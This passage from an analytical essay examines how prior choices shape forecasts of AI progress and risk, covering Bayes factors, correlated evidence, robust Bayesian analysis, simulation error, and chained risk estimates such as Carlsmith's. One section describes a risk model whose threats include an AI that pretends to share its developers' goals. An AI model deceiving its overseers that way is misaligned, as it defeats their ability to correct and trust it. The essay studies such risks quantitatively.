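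Naam, however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. He bases this on data from inside OpenAI and Google, with little or none from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so he and METR could both be right. If a forecaster thinks Naam's data have likelihoods in the ratio 4:3:2, the combined ratio for the two findings is 4:6:8, or 2:3:4. The probability of rapid progress is then 44%, 20% or 9%, depending on the prior.

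### Evidence strong enough to reach 90%

A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, so the Bayes factor needed to reach 90% is 9 divided by the prior odds of rapid progress.

| Prior | Prior odds of rapid progress | Bayes factor needed for 90% | Highest chance the evidence can have without rapid progress | Independent findings needed, each 1:2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 to 2 | 18 | 5.6% | 4 |
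| Survey | 14 to 86 | About 55 | 1.8% | 5 |
| Analogy | 5 to 95 | 171 | 0.6% | 6 |

These Bayes factors compare rapid progress with the other two scenarios combined. In the worked example, the factor is 2.7 under the uniform prior, 2.6 under the survey prior and 3.2 under the analogy prior. It varies because each prior weights the other two scenarios differently. The analogy prior gives most of that weight to slow progress, the scenario under which the finding is least probable.

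The last column is more encouraging than the others, since someone with the analogy prior needs only two more findings than someone with the uniform prior. The difference is small because the factors multiply, which they do only if the findings are independent.

The fourth column shows how strong a single piece of evidence would have to be. Even if rapid progress guaranteed a result, a forecaster with the analogy prior would have to think the result had less than a 0.6% chance of happening without it. A high score on a programming test wouldn't meet that requirement, since it could well happen under moderate progress too. Robots that can work in any home or factory might meet it, but they are already in the definition of the rapid scenario, and most other evidence this strong would also be part of that scenario coming true.

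Mathematics provides a real example of a large surprise. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

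For someone who also gave the event a 7% probability and held the analogy prior, Bayes' rule multiplies the 5% prior for rapid progress by the event's probability under rapid progress, then divides by 7%. The probability under rapid progress can't exceed 1, so the posterior can't exceed 5/7, or 71%. It would probably be far lower, because the rapid scenario also requires AI to write prize-winning books and work in factories, and a proof is little evidence of either.

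METR's finding changed many forecasts by a Bayes factor much smaller than 55. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most bullish of its authors had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. After the finding, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If one author's probability of arrival by the end of 2027 rose from 25% to 55% (both figures are guesses), the implied Bayes factor is only 3.7.

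### Why correlated evidence counts for less

Suppose we observe four benchmark results, each 60% probable under rapid progress and 20% probable otherwise. Each result alone would triple the odds of rapid progress. Multiplying the four factors of 3 gives 81, which would raise the survey prior's 14% to 93%.

However, one improvement in language models often raises all four scores. Once the first result is known, each of the others might be 90% probable under rapid progress and 75% probable otherwise, a factor of 1.2. The combined factor is then 3 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 5.2, and the probability under the survey prior rises to only 46%. The factor for each new result should be based on how probable that result was given the results already counted. The apparent factor of 65 from the four AI questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament shrinks for the same reason.

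METR's report shows how the same finding can be strong evidence for one person and weak evidence for another. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he made only minor changes to his forecasts because the report agreed with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate that research was going at least 1.5 times as fast. Someone who believed the companies' claims would already have counted most of this evidence, so the report should change their forecasts less than those of someone who suspected the companies of exaggerating. That suspicion was reasonable, because the companies benefit when people think their products are improving quickly.

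The revised forecasts that Mowshowitz collected, including those of Paul Christiano and Dwarkesh Patel, add separate evidence of an acceleration only to the extent that these people noticed something in the report that other readers missed. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, cite studies that found strong correlations between experts' judgements, and warn that treating those judgements as independent is always problematic when the experts have seen the same data. If the errors of five equally good forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the average of their forecasts is about as informative as 1.5 independent forecasts.

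Using different methods of measurement helps somewhat more. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to forecast when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue. The earlier method used the length of tasks that AI can complete. A better model improves all three measures at once, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations, but it guards against a fault in one measure, such as a benchmark that resembles real work too little.

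### Measuring prior sensitivity

The simplest measure is a slope. If x is the logarithm of the odds, then p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the slope of p with respect to x is

p(1 − p)

The rate at which a probability p changes with its natural log-odds is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls towards zero at both ends. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but raises 5% only to 9.5% and 99% only to 99.5%. Two forecasters whose odds differ by a factor of two therefore have the largest gap between their probabilities when those probabilities are near 50%.

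The slope at the posterior divided by the slope at the prior gives the number of points the posterior moves for each one-point change in the prior, if the other scenarios keep their proportions to one another. In the worked example, the posterior moves 1.1 points under the uniform prior, 1.7 under the survey prior and 2.6 under the analogy prior. A forecaster who can't say whether the historical record supports a prior of 5% or 6% should therefore expect a difference of more than two points in the posterior.

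Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, give an example in which a report that people are leaving a building, combined with an absence of smoke, raises the probability that someone tampered with the fire alarm from 2% to 50%. With a prior of 3.6%, the same evidence would have raised it to 65%. They conclude that results are most fragile when a very small or very large prior leads to a posterior near the middle. This happens when surprising evidence supports a scenario that few people took seriously.

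The slope shows the effect of small changes in the prior. For large changes, a forecaster can use robust Bayesian analysis, which calculates the range of results across a set of priors. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) traces this approach to the statisticians George Box and Peter Huber, and describes a version that also varies the likelihoods.

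In the worked example, the range for rapid progress is 5–33% before the evidence and 14–57% after it. Adding the forecaster who accepts Naam's data, with likelihoods of 2:3:4, extends the range to 9–57%. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) uses the term "dilation" for cases where the posterior range is wider than the prior range. The evidence was still useful, and the range widened because all three probabilities moved up, closer to 50%, where a given difference in odds covers more percentage points. Opposite evidence, with likelihoods of 4:2:1, would narrow the range to about 1.5–14%.

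The range depends on which priors the forecaster includes, and it is much narrower with only groups from the economists' survey. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6% and the general public gave it 18.1%, and updating on the finding raises these to 28% and 37%. In this survey, which group's prior the forecaster uses matters less than whether they use a survey at all. A set that includes every possible prior gives a range of 0–100% whatever the evidence is.

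Contamination is a compromise between these extremes. The forecaster keeps a base prior but admits that some of it could be wrong:

new prior = (1 − ε) × base prior + ε × any other prior

Here ε is the share of the weight left free. *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (2019) justifies using such classes by the difficulty of choosing a single prior. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) explains that to find the extremes, we need only put all the free weight on one scenario at a time.

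Suppose 80% of the weight goes to the survey's prior, which gives rapid progress 14%, and the remaining 20% can go to any scenario. The probability of rapid progress is then 11% (0.8 × 14%) if none of the free weight goes to it and 31% if all of it does. After evidence with a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of rapid progress over everything else, this range becomes 34–64%. Someone who is 80% committed to the economists' figures could therefore end up above or below 50%.

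With three scenarios and likelihoods of 1:2:4, the result is 23–54%. The low end does not come from giving the free weight to slow progress, which would leave rapid progress at 26%. It comes from giving it to moderate progress, the stronger rival once the evidence is in. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) includes Huber's general formula for both ends:

highest = (P + kr)/(1 + kr)

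lowest = P/(1 + ks)

P is the scenario's posterior probability under the base prior, and k is ε/(1 − ε). The ratio r is the scenario's likelihood divided by the average likelihood under the base prior, and s is the same ratio for the rival scenario with the highest likelihood. Here P is 0.296, k is 0.25, r is 4/1.89 and s is 2/1.89.

Choosing ε also takes judgement. A forecaster could base it on how often similar surveys have been badly wrong, but few have had their questions resolved. It may be more useful to report how large ε must be before a conclusion changes.

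### Conclusions that survive a change of prior

Under all three priors, METR's finding makes rapid progress more likely and slow progress less likely, and rapid progress has an updated probability of at least 14%. Someone who needs only those facts doesn't have to choose between the priors, but the ranking of the scenarios depends on that choice. From most to least probable, the order is rapid, moderate, slow under the uniform prior and slow, moderate, rapid under the analogy prior.

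Some conclusions need no prior because they hold in every scenario. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* expects AI to operate more autonomously by 2030 than it does now, even in its slower scenarios. Such a conclusion could still be wrong if the scenarios leave out a future that contradicts it.

Many decisions depend on whether a probability passes a threshold. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would save $10 billion in the event of rapid progress, it is worth taking when the probability of rapid progress is above 10%. Before METR's finding, only the analogy prior, at 5%, was too low to justify the precaution. After the finding, all three probabilities are high enough to justify it, even though they are further apart than before.

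If the precaution would save only $4 billion, the threshold is 25%, and the precaution is still not justified under the analogy prior. The choice among these priors affects the decision only if the threshold lies between 14% and 57%.

A forecaster can also calculate the prior at which a decision changes. Rapid progress needs a prior of at least about 24–28% to end above 50% after the finding, depending on how the rest is divided between slow and moderate progress. Two people who disagree can then discuss whether the prior for rapid progress should be above or below about a quarter, which is easier than deciding which of the three methods is best.

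The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects to basing policy on such numbers at all, because estimates of extinction risk don't come from any validated method and governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection is strongest when defensible priors lead to different decisions, since an official would then be imposing a choice of prior on everyone else. It is much weaker when every plausible prior supports the same action. Declining to act also depends on a belief about the probability, even if nobody states it.

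Tying the trigger to something measurable, instead of a scenario's probability, reduces the role of the prior but doesn't remove it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR estimates a speed-up of about 2x but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x. If a threshold lies inside that range, people's priors about how fast AI would progress will influence whether they think the company has crossed it.

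### Choosing among the three

The survey prior contains the most information about AI, but it also goes out of date fastest. Todd, who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Surveying the panel again helps only if panelists change their forecasts. Over nine months, 74% of those who answered both times moved their forecast of AI's importance by no more than one point on the institute's scale.

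Surveys don't always underestimate the pace of AI progress, though. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research, although many respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, according to Todd. A survey prior may therefore stay accurate longer for a scenario about the economy than for one about what AI can do.

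| | Uniform | Expert survey | Historical analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information used | Only the list of scenarios | What respondents knew when they answered, including recent AI results | How often, or how fast, comparable efforts succeeded |
| Arbitrary choice behind it | Where one scenario ends and the next begins | Whom to ask, how to word the question and how to combine the answers | Which past cases count as comparable |
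| How it fails | Splitting a scenario changes the answer, and far-fetched scenarios start too high | Respondents share the same blind spots and err in the same direction | Developments without a precedent, such as AI that speeds up AI research, start too low |
| How fast it goes out of date | Only when events overtake a scenario on the list | Within months when AI is improving quickly | Slowly, but the forecaster must add all the recent evidence separately |
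| When it is the best of the three | The scenarios were drawn to be about equally likely, or the aim is to see what the evidence does alone | A recent survey used the same scenarios, and the date of the answers is known | The outcome depends on slow processes with many completed cases, such as adoption by companies |

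## How priors spread through models with many linked hypotheses

In a model with three scenarios, a forecaster can look at the whole prior at once. In larger models, each scenario combines several hypotheses, and the forecaster sets a prior on each hypothesis instead of on the scenario. Small disagreements about each hypothesis can then become a large disagreement about the scenario.

If the hypotheses are independent, the probability of a scenario that requires all of them is the product of their probabilities. A scenario that requires six hypotheses has a probability of 1.6% if each is 50% likely, 4.7% if each is 60% likely and 11.8% if each is 70% likely. Hardly anyone could justify choosing 60% over 50% for a single hypothesis about AI, but that choice triples the scenario's probability when there are six hypotheses and multiplies it by about nine when there are twelve.

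Links between hypotheses also change the probability that they are true together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to AI doing most AI research by the end of 2030, and thinks rapid economic growth is 70% likely if that happens and 10% likely if it doesn't. The probability of rapid growth is then 22%, and the probability of both is 14%. Ignoring the link and multiplying 20% by 22% would give only 4.4% for both.

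Because of this link, changing one prior also changes probabilities elsewhere in the model. If the forecaster raises the first probability from 20% to 40%, the probability of rapid growth rises from 22% to 34%, even though nobody has reconsidered economic growth.

### Six hypotheses and 64 scenarios

*AI Futures* (2024), an unsigned web study subtitled "A Computational Analysis", is a convenient example because it publishes a probability for each hypothesis. (It is a different work from the AI Futures Project's model of AI timelines.) It covers the years 2025 to 2050 and asks six questions with two possible answers each:

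- Will AI progress keep accelerating?
- Will anyone build AGI?
- Will AI complement workers or displace them?
- Will AI be safe?
- Will many organisations develop it, or only a few?
- Will democratic government survive?

The answers can combine in 64 ways. Every hypothesis starts at 50%, so every scenario starts at 1/64.

The chapter *Evidence Assessment* explains how 120 sources then move the hypotheses away from 50%. Each source gets a quality score between 0 and 1, based on its authority (40% of the score), methodology (30%), recency (20%) and replication (10%). The update is

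new log-odds = old log-odds ± (quality − 0.5) × relevance

with a plus sign if the source supports the hypothesis and a minus sign if it supports the opposite. A supporting source with a quality of 0.8 and a relevance of 1 adds 0.3 to the log-odds, which is a Bayes factor of about 1.35. Twenty such sources would multiply the odds by about 400.

This formula resembles Bayes' rule, but it uses a score for the quality of a source where Bayes' rule uses how strongly the findings favour one answer over the other. A careful government report should hardly move the odds if its findings are about equally likely under either answer. Under the formula, a supporting source with a quality score below 0.5 even lowers the probability of the hypothesis it supports. The formula also treats every source as independent, so it counts growing investment and growing computing power as separate evidence of accelerating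 progress, though the investment largely pays for the computing power.

Even so, anyone can calculate how a different prior would have changed the six final probabilities. The table does this for the scenario with the highest probability in the study. The middle column has the published figures. The other two show the results of applying the same evidence to a prior for each of the six outcomes of 40% in one column and 60% in the other.

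| Outcome in the most probable scenario | Start at 40% | Start at 50% (published) | Start at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress keeps accelerating | 87% | 91% | 94% |
| Nobody builds AGI | 46% | 56% | 65% |
| AI displaces workers | 67% | 75% | 82% |
| AI is safe | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| A few organisations control development | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| Government becomes authoritarian | 54% | 64% | 73% |
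| All six, if independent | 5.0% | 11.3% | 21.1% |

Each row differs by at most about 20 points between the first and last columns, but the probability of the whole scenario differs by a factor of four.

For one scenario in which AI turns out to be safe, multiplying the published probabilities gives 11.3%, and *All 64 Scenarios Detailed* reports 11.6%. The small difference is surprising because the study assumes 22 causal links between its hypotheses, such as faster progress making AGI more likely. The links may matter more in other scenarios. For the same scenario but with unsafe AI, multiplication gives 7.6% and the study reports 4.0%.

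The AGI hypothesis shows most clearly how much a 50% prior can contribute to a result. The study's evidence moves the probability from 50% to 44.3%, so the combined Bayes factor is 0.443/0.557, or about 0.8. With the same evidence, a forecaster who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would end at odds of about 1 to 5, which is 17%. The study describes its 44% as a toss-up in which the evidence supports both outcomes equally. That fairly describes the evidence, but evidence that favours neither side leaves forecasters roughly where they began, so one who began at 20% would not call the question a toss-up.

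This one change also alters the probability of every scenario. The most probable one, which has no AGI, rises from 11.3% to 16.9%. The second most probable, which differs only in having AGI, falls from 9.0% to 3.4%, so the first is now about five times as likely as the second.

### Reweighting the evidence and changing the links

The study sorts its scenarios into three groups. In Adaptive Integration, people and institutions adjust successfully to rapid progress. In Fragmented Disruption, rapid progress leads to social breakdown and authoritarian government. In Constrained Evolution, societies deliberately slow AI down. The chapter *Robustness Testing* reports how the probabilities of these groups change with different evidence weights or different links between hypotheses.

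| Version of the model | Adaptive Integration | Fragmented Disruption | Constrained Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| All evidence weighted equally | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Expert surveys only | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Historical evidence weighted most | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| No links between hypotheses | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| Simple additive links | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| All-or-nothing links | 55% | 25% | 20% |

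The second, third and fourth rows change how much each kind of evidence moves the hypotheses away from 50%. All three keep 50% as the prior, so they do not compare uniform, expert-survey and historical-analogy priors. Changing the prior itself could have a larger effect, as it does for AGI.

*Robustness Testing* concludes that Adaptive Integration is always the most probable group, but in its own figures Constrained Evolution comes first when historical evidence has the most weight, and Fragmented Disruption comes first when there are no links. Changing the links also moves the probabilities more than reweighting the evidence does. Adaptive Integration ranges from 35% to 42% in the first four rows, but from 20% to 55% when the links change.

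Another test in the same chapter comes closer to swapping a prior. It varies the final probability that AI progress keeps accelerating, which was originally 91%. Lowering it to 85% reduces the probability of Adaptive Integration from 42% to 36%, while raising it to 95% increases that probability to 47%. Given the study's evidence, a forecaster would reach 85% by starting from a prior of about 36% instead of 50%, and 95% by starting from about 65%. A prior of about 19% would lead to a final probability of 70%, at which Constrained Evolution becomes the most probable group, with 45%. A forecaster who expected AI to develop like most earlier technologies could easily have started with a prior that low.

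Nobody can check the figures for the three groups. The study has placeholders instead of author and institution names, and in the code published in *Computational Details*, the function that should apply the causal links is empty. The study's most probable scenario is coded as authoritarian but described as democratic. Constrained Evolution gets 27%, although its definition requires slow progress, which has a probability of only 8.9%. Applying the published definitions to the six final probabilities, without any links, gives the three groups about 30%, 49% and 1%, and leaves about a fifth of the probability in no group. The table therefore illustrates how such a model can be tested, but provides little evidence about the future of AI.

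### Why more simulation runs do not help

According to its front page, the study ran 1.3 billion simulations. These draw their values from distributions around the six final probabilities. According to *Monte Carlo Results*, the results varied by ±15.2% after 100 runs and only ±0.5% after 5,000.

This variation is sampling error, the difference between the average of the runs so far and the average that the same model would give after infinitely many. When a simulation estimates a probability p by counting how often something happens in N independent runs, the typical size of the error is

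√(p(1 − p)/N)

For a scenario with a probability of 11.3%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points after 100 runs, 0.3 points after 10,000 and 0.03 points after a million. More runs only give a more precise estimate of what follows from the inputs. If the forecaster instead starts the hypothesis on AGI at 20%, a million runs will give 16.9% with similar precision. The gap between the two results comes from the change in the prior, so more runs can't close it.

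A narrow range from a simulation can also come from an assumption built into the model. *Monte Carlo Results* gives the probabilities of the three groups an uncertainty of around ±11% in 2025, shrinking to ±1% by 2050. It attributes this narrowing to societies becoming locked into one path. Most forecasters would be less sure about 2050 than about the next few years, and the study's inputs are very uncertain. The 95% interval for its hypothesis on government, which helps to define all three groups, is 49 percentage points wide.

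A risk assessment posted as a preprint in June 2026 has a similarly narrow range for a different reason. It estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The model has six threats, and each has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might fail. One threat is an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals. This has a starting probability of 20%, and its three barriers have failure probabilities of 60%, 50% and 45%, so it contributes

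0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

Adding up the six threats at their central values gives 12.4%, close to the simulated median. The inputs are effectively priors, though they aren't called that. The researchers took them from surveys and reports on AI risk, and where a source gave no suitable number, they inferred one from its content.

Each input has a fairly wide range; the starting probability of the deceptive AI, for example, runs from 15% to 30%. The final interval is much narrower because the simulation draws every input independently, so in almost every run some high values offset some low ones. In reality, a researcher who is too optimistic about one barrier is probably too optimistic about others, and the same alignment technique is a barrier against three of the six threats.

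In the preprint's own sensitivity test, setting the starting probabilities of all six threats to their lowest values reduces the result to about 8.2%, and setting them to their highest raises it to 17.9%. Both are well outside the 90% interval. With every input in the model at its lowest value, the result would be 4.3%, and with every input at its highest, it would be 30%. These extremes are unlikely, but stronger correlation between the inputs would make results near them more likely. The researchers acknowledge that they left out correlated failures, yet they treat the narrow interval as a sign that the result is robust, when it mainly reflects the assumption of independence.

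### Distributions in a chain of conditions

The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* applies a similar simulation to a chain of six steps and gets a surprisingly low result. The steps come from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which all six must happen for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. The essay's author surveyed readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk, using a version of these steps, and received 42 responses. The averages below assume somebody has built AGI, and each step assumes the earlier ones have happened.

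| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets access to inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
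| All six steps multiplied | 18.7% |

Here too, a single input can change the result a good deal. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave the fifth step 75.9% instead of 57.0%, which alone would raise the product from 18.7% to 24.9%.

The essay's main argument is that multiplying averages hides the uncertainty in each step. Its method comes from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer for the first step, another's for the second and so on, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulated results. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the average the essay highlights, was 1.6%.

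A smaller example shows why most results are low. Suppose a catastrophe requires two conditions, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each condition is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the four equally likely combinations give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are far below 25%, because one low number is enough to make the product low. With six such conditions, the median result would be 0.07%.

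However, the mean of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81% is still 25%. For independent inputs, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. Replacing point estimates with distributions therefore changes the typical result but not the mean.

### Which average to use

Several readers of the essay objected that a forecaster needs the mean. If a coin toss decides whether we live in a world with a 1% risk or one with a 99% risk, the probability of catastrophe is 50%, even though neither world has that risk. One reader pointed out that the essay's results gave a 7.6% chance of a world in which the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, which is more than the headline figure of 1.6%.

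Another reader described a bet that wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The mean is 25%, which is high enough to accept a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, so anyone who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

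The readers are right that when a forecaster has a distribution over possible worlds, the probability of an event is the ordinary mean of its probabilities across those worlds. The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to pool several people's forecasts of the same event. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 simulated results was 9.65%.

That is still only about half of 18.7%, even though using distributions should leave the mean unchanged. The difference arises because the averages in the table of six steps are geometric means of odds. In reply to a reader, the essay's author multiplied the ordinary means instead and got 9.74%, almost exactly the mean of the simulation, so adding uncertainty to the steps barely lowered the mean. Averaging each question differently caused the fall from 18.7% to about 10%, and averaging the results differently caused the further fall to 1.6%.

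The author replied that the distribution matters more than any average, and this part of the argument still holds. If the risk is either very low or very high, finding out which is valuable because the two cases call for different precautions. The essay suggests that research on whether people could contain a misaligned AI would help most in telling the two cases apart.

But the survey may not contain the distribution that this argument needs. Two people might both answer 50%, one because they think everything depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, and the other because they think the problem is either very easy or very hard and can't tell which. Only the second believes in separate low-risk and high-risk worlds. The spread in the simulation comes from disagreement between respondents, but the essay interprets it as a spread of possible worlds.

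The geometric average is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. Removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the result from 1.6% to about 7%. A forecaster who takes 1.6% as a prior is therefore relying heavily on the most optimistic respondents.

### When one person's answers belong together

Correlation is a more serious problem for the essay's method, as its author agreed. The simulation takes each step's probability from a different respondent, which breaks up any consistent view a respondent holds. One reader imagined an optimist who gives every step 10% and a pessimist who gives every step 99%. The optimist's overall risk is one in a million and the pessimist's is 94%, so the mean with equal weights is 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 2.6%, because 63 of the 64 combinations include at least one of the optimist's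 low numbers.

Which calculation is right depends on why the two disagree. If their answers to the six questions came from six unrelated pieces of knowledge, mixing their answers would be reasonable. More likely, they disagree because they have different general views of AI. In that case, learning that the pessimist was wrong about the first step should make us trust the pessimist less on the other five, and a simulation that mixes answers can't make that adjustment.

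The survey data allow a direct test. After another reader suggested it, the author multiplied each respondent's own six answers and averaged the results.

| Treatment of the same survey answers | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from a randomly chosen respondent | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's six answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping the answers together nearly doubles the ordinary mean. The author thought this change did not invalidate the approach, because the uncertainty already spans more than a factor of ten. That is a fair defence of the claim that most simulated results are low, but it does little to support the headline figure. The same 42 people's answers can produce a prior of 1.6% or 17.3%, depending on two choices about how to process them.

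Other critics thought that a single chain was the wrong structure, because a catastrophe could happen in several ways and a chain describes only one. *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, from a 2026 project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, instead uses a tree of mutually exclusive branches. Each branch has a probability and a forecast of doom if that branch occurs, and the total is the sum of these forecasts weighted by the branch probabilities. A very low forecast for one branch therefore has a limited effect on the total. If three branches have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% and doom is 20% likely in each, the total is 20%. Changing the forecast for the first branch to zero lowers the total to 14%, whereas a zero at any step in a chain makes the result zero.

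### Sampling one expert at a time

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, handle correlated judgements simply. They model risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks by estimating the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. For each input, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those limits. The researchers fit a distribution to these answers and run a simulation.

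In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws all the inputs from that expert's distributions. If the expert thinks AI helps attackers at every step, the whole run reflects that view. This method would give the mean of 47% for the optimist and the pessimist, and would show that it comes from two people who disagree completely.

Experts' estimates also need to be consistent with one another. Murray and colleagues warn that if experts estimate many narrow steps, each expert may have a different mechanism in mind, and the combined estimates may then describe no coherent attack. They recommend splitting a step only until an expert can estimate it. They also avoid steps that an attack doesn't need and steps that could fail for the same reason as an earlier one, since counting one obstacle twice makes the product of the probabilities too low.

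Picking one expert at a time preserves the differences between experts, but it does not link the errors within one expert's answers. Suppose an expert thinks attackers are equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Skilled attackers would succeed at each step 90% of the time, and unskilled ones 10% of the time. The expert therefore estimates a 50% chance of success at each step, and treating two steps as independent gives a 25% chance of completing both. But the same attacker has to complete both steps, so the chance is the average of 81% and 1%, which is 41%. For three steps, it is 36.5% instead of 12.5%.

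Murray and colleagues handle this by adding the shared cause to the model. Skill becomes a separate input that the computer draws first, and the success of each step depends on it. For cases where nobody can identify the shared cause, they mention copulas, functions that make several quantities move together without changing the distribution of any one of them. They left copulas out of their own cyberattack models to keep the models simple.

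Murray and colleagues' method omits some links, such as the one between the number of attackers and the chance of success. More people would probably attempt an attack that is likely to succeed. If so, the model underestimates the average damage, for the same reason that the two-step attack came out at 25% instead of 41%. The models also give no probability to successful attacks by routes that nobody included, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

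## When the rest of the model matters more than the prior

Changing the prior can greatly change a large model's scenario probabilities but barely change its forecast of an outcome such as economic growth. That forecast is the average of the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, so the prior matters only to the extent that those forecasts differ. Suppose growth would be 2% a year with slow AI progress and 3% with rapid progress. Two people who disagree by 30 percentage points about the probability of rapid progress would then disagree by only 0.3 points about expected growth. If growth with rapid progress were 20%, they would disagree by 5.4 points.

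### What economists expect in each scenario

The survey used for the survey prior in the three-scenario example also asked about the economy in each scenario. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants took eight hours on average to complete the survey. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers, which hardly changed the results.

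Every group considered rapid progress the least likely scenario. The scenarios describe only what AI can do by the end of 2030, so any delay in putting it to use is part of the conditional forecasts. The table shows the median economist's forecasts for the United States.

| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
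| Annual economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, start of 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. The gap between scenarios grows with time. For 2050, the median economist expects 59.2% after slow AI progress and 55.0% after rapid AI progress, a difference of about 11 million people at today's population. Karger and colleagues warn that the difference is not purely an effect of AI, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

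The growth forecasts are surprisingly low for a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The American economy grew faster, by about 4% a year, from 1951 to 1973. The economists' most common explanation was that electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Karger and colleagues add that participants may have relied too much on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Historical analogy therefore affects these forecasts even if the modeller takes the scenario probabilities from elsewhere.

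### Expected growth under the three priors

The table combines the economists' conditional forecasts for 2025–2029 with each of the three priors from the worked example. The last column uses the posteriors after METR's finding, which range from 14% to 57% for rapid progress.

| Prior | Slow / moderate / rapid | Expected growth | After METR's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33 / 33 / 33 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
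| Survey | 39 / 47 / 14 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Analogy | 70 / 25 / 5 | 2.2% | 2.4% |

A fourfold difference in the probability of rapid progress therefore changes the growth forecast by half a percentage point. The calculation is approximate because it treats medians as means, but with the survey's own probabilities it gives 2.5%, the same as the median economist's forecast without an assumed scenario. Participation in 2030 also varies little, from 60.5% under the uniform prior to 61.2% under the analogy prior.

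The modeller's choice of whose conditional forecasts to use matters more than the prior. The median growth forecasts for 2045–2049 among AI experts, a group that combines the industry and policy participants, are 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3% in the three scenarios.

| Prior | With economists' forecasts | With AI experts' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Survey | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Analogy | 2.3% | 3.1% |

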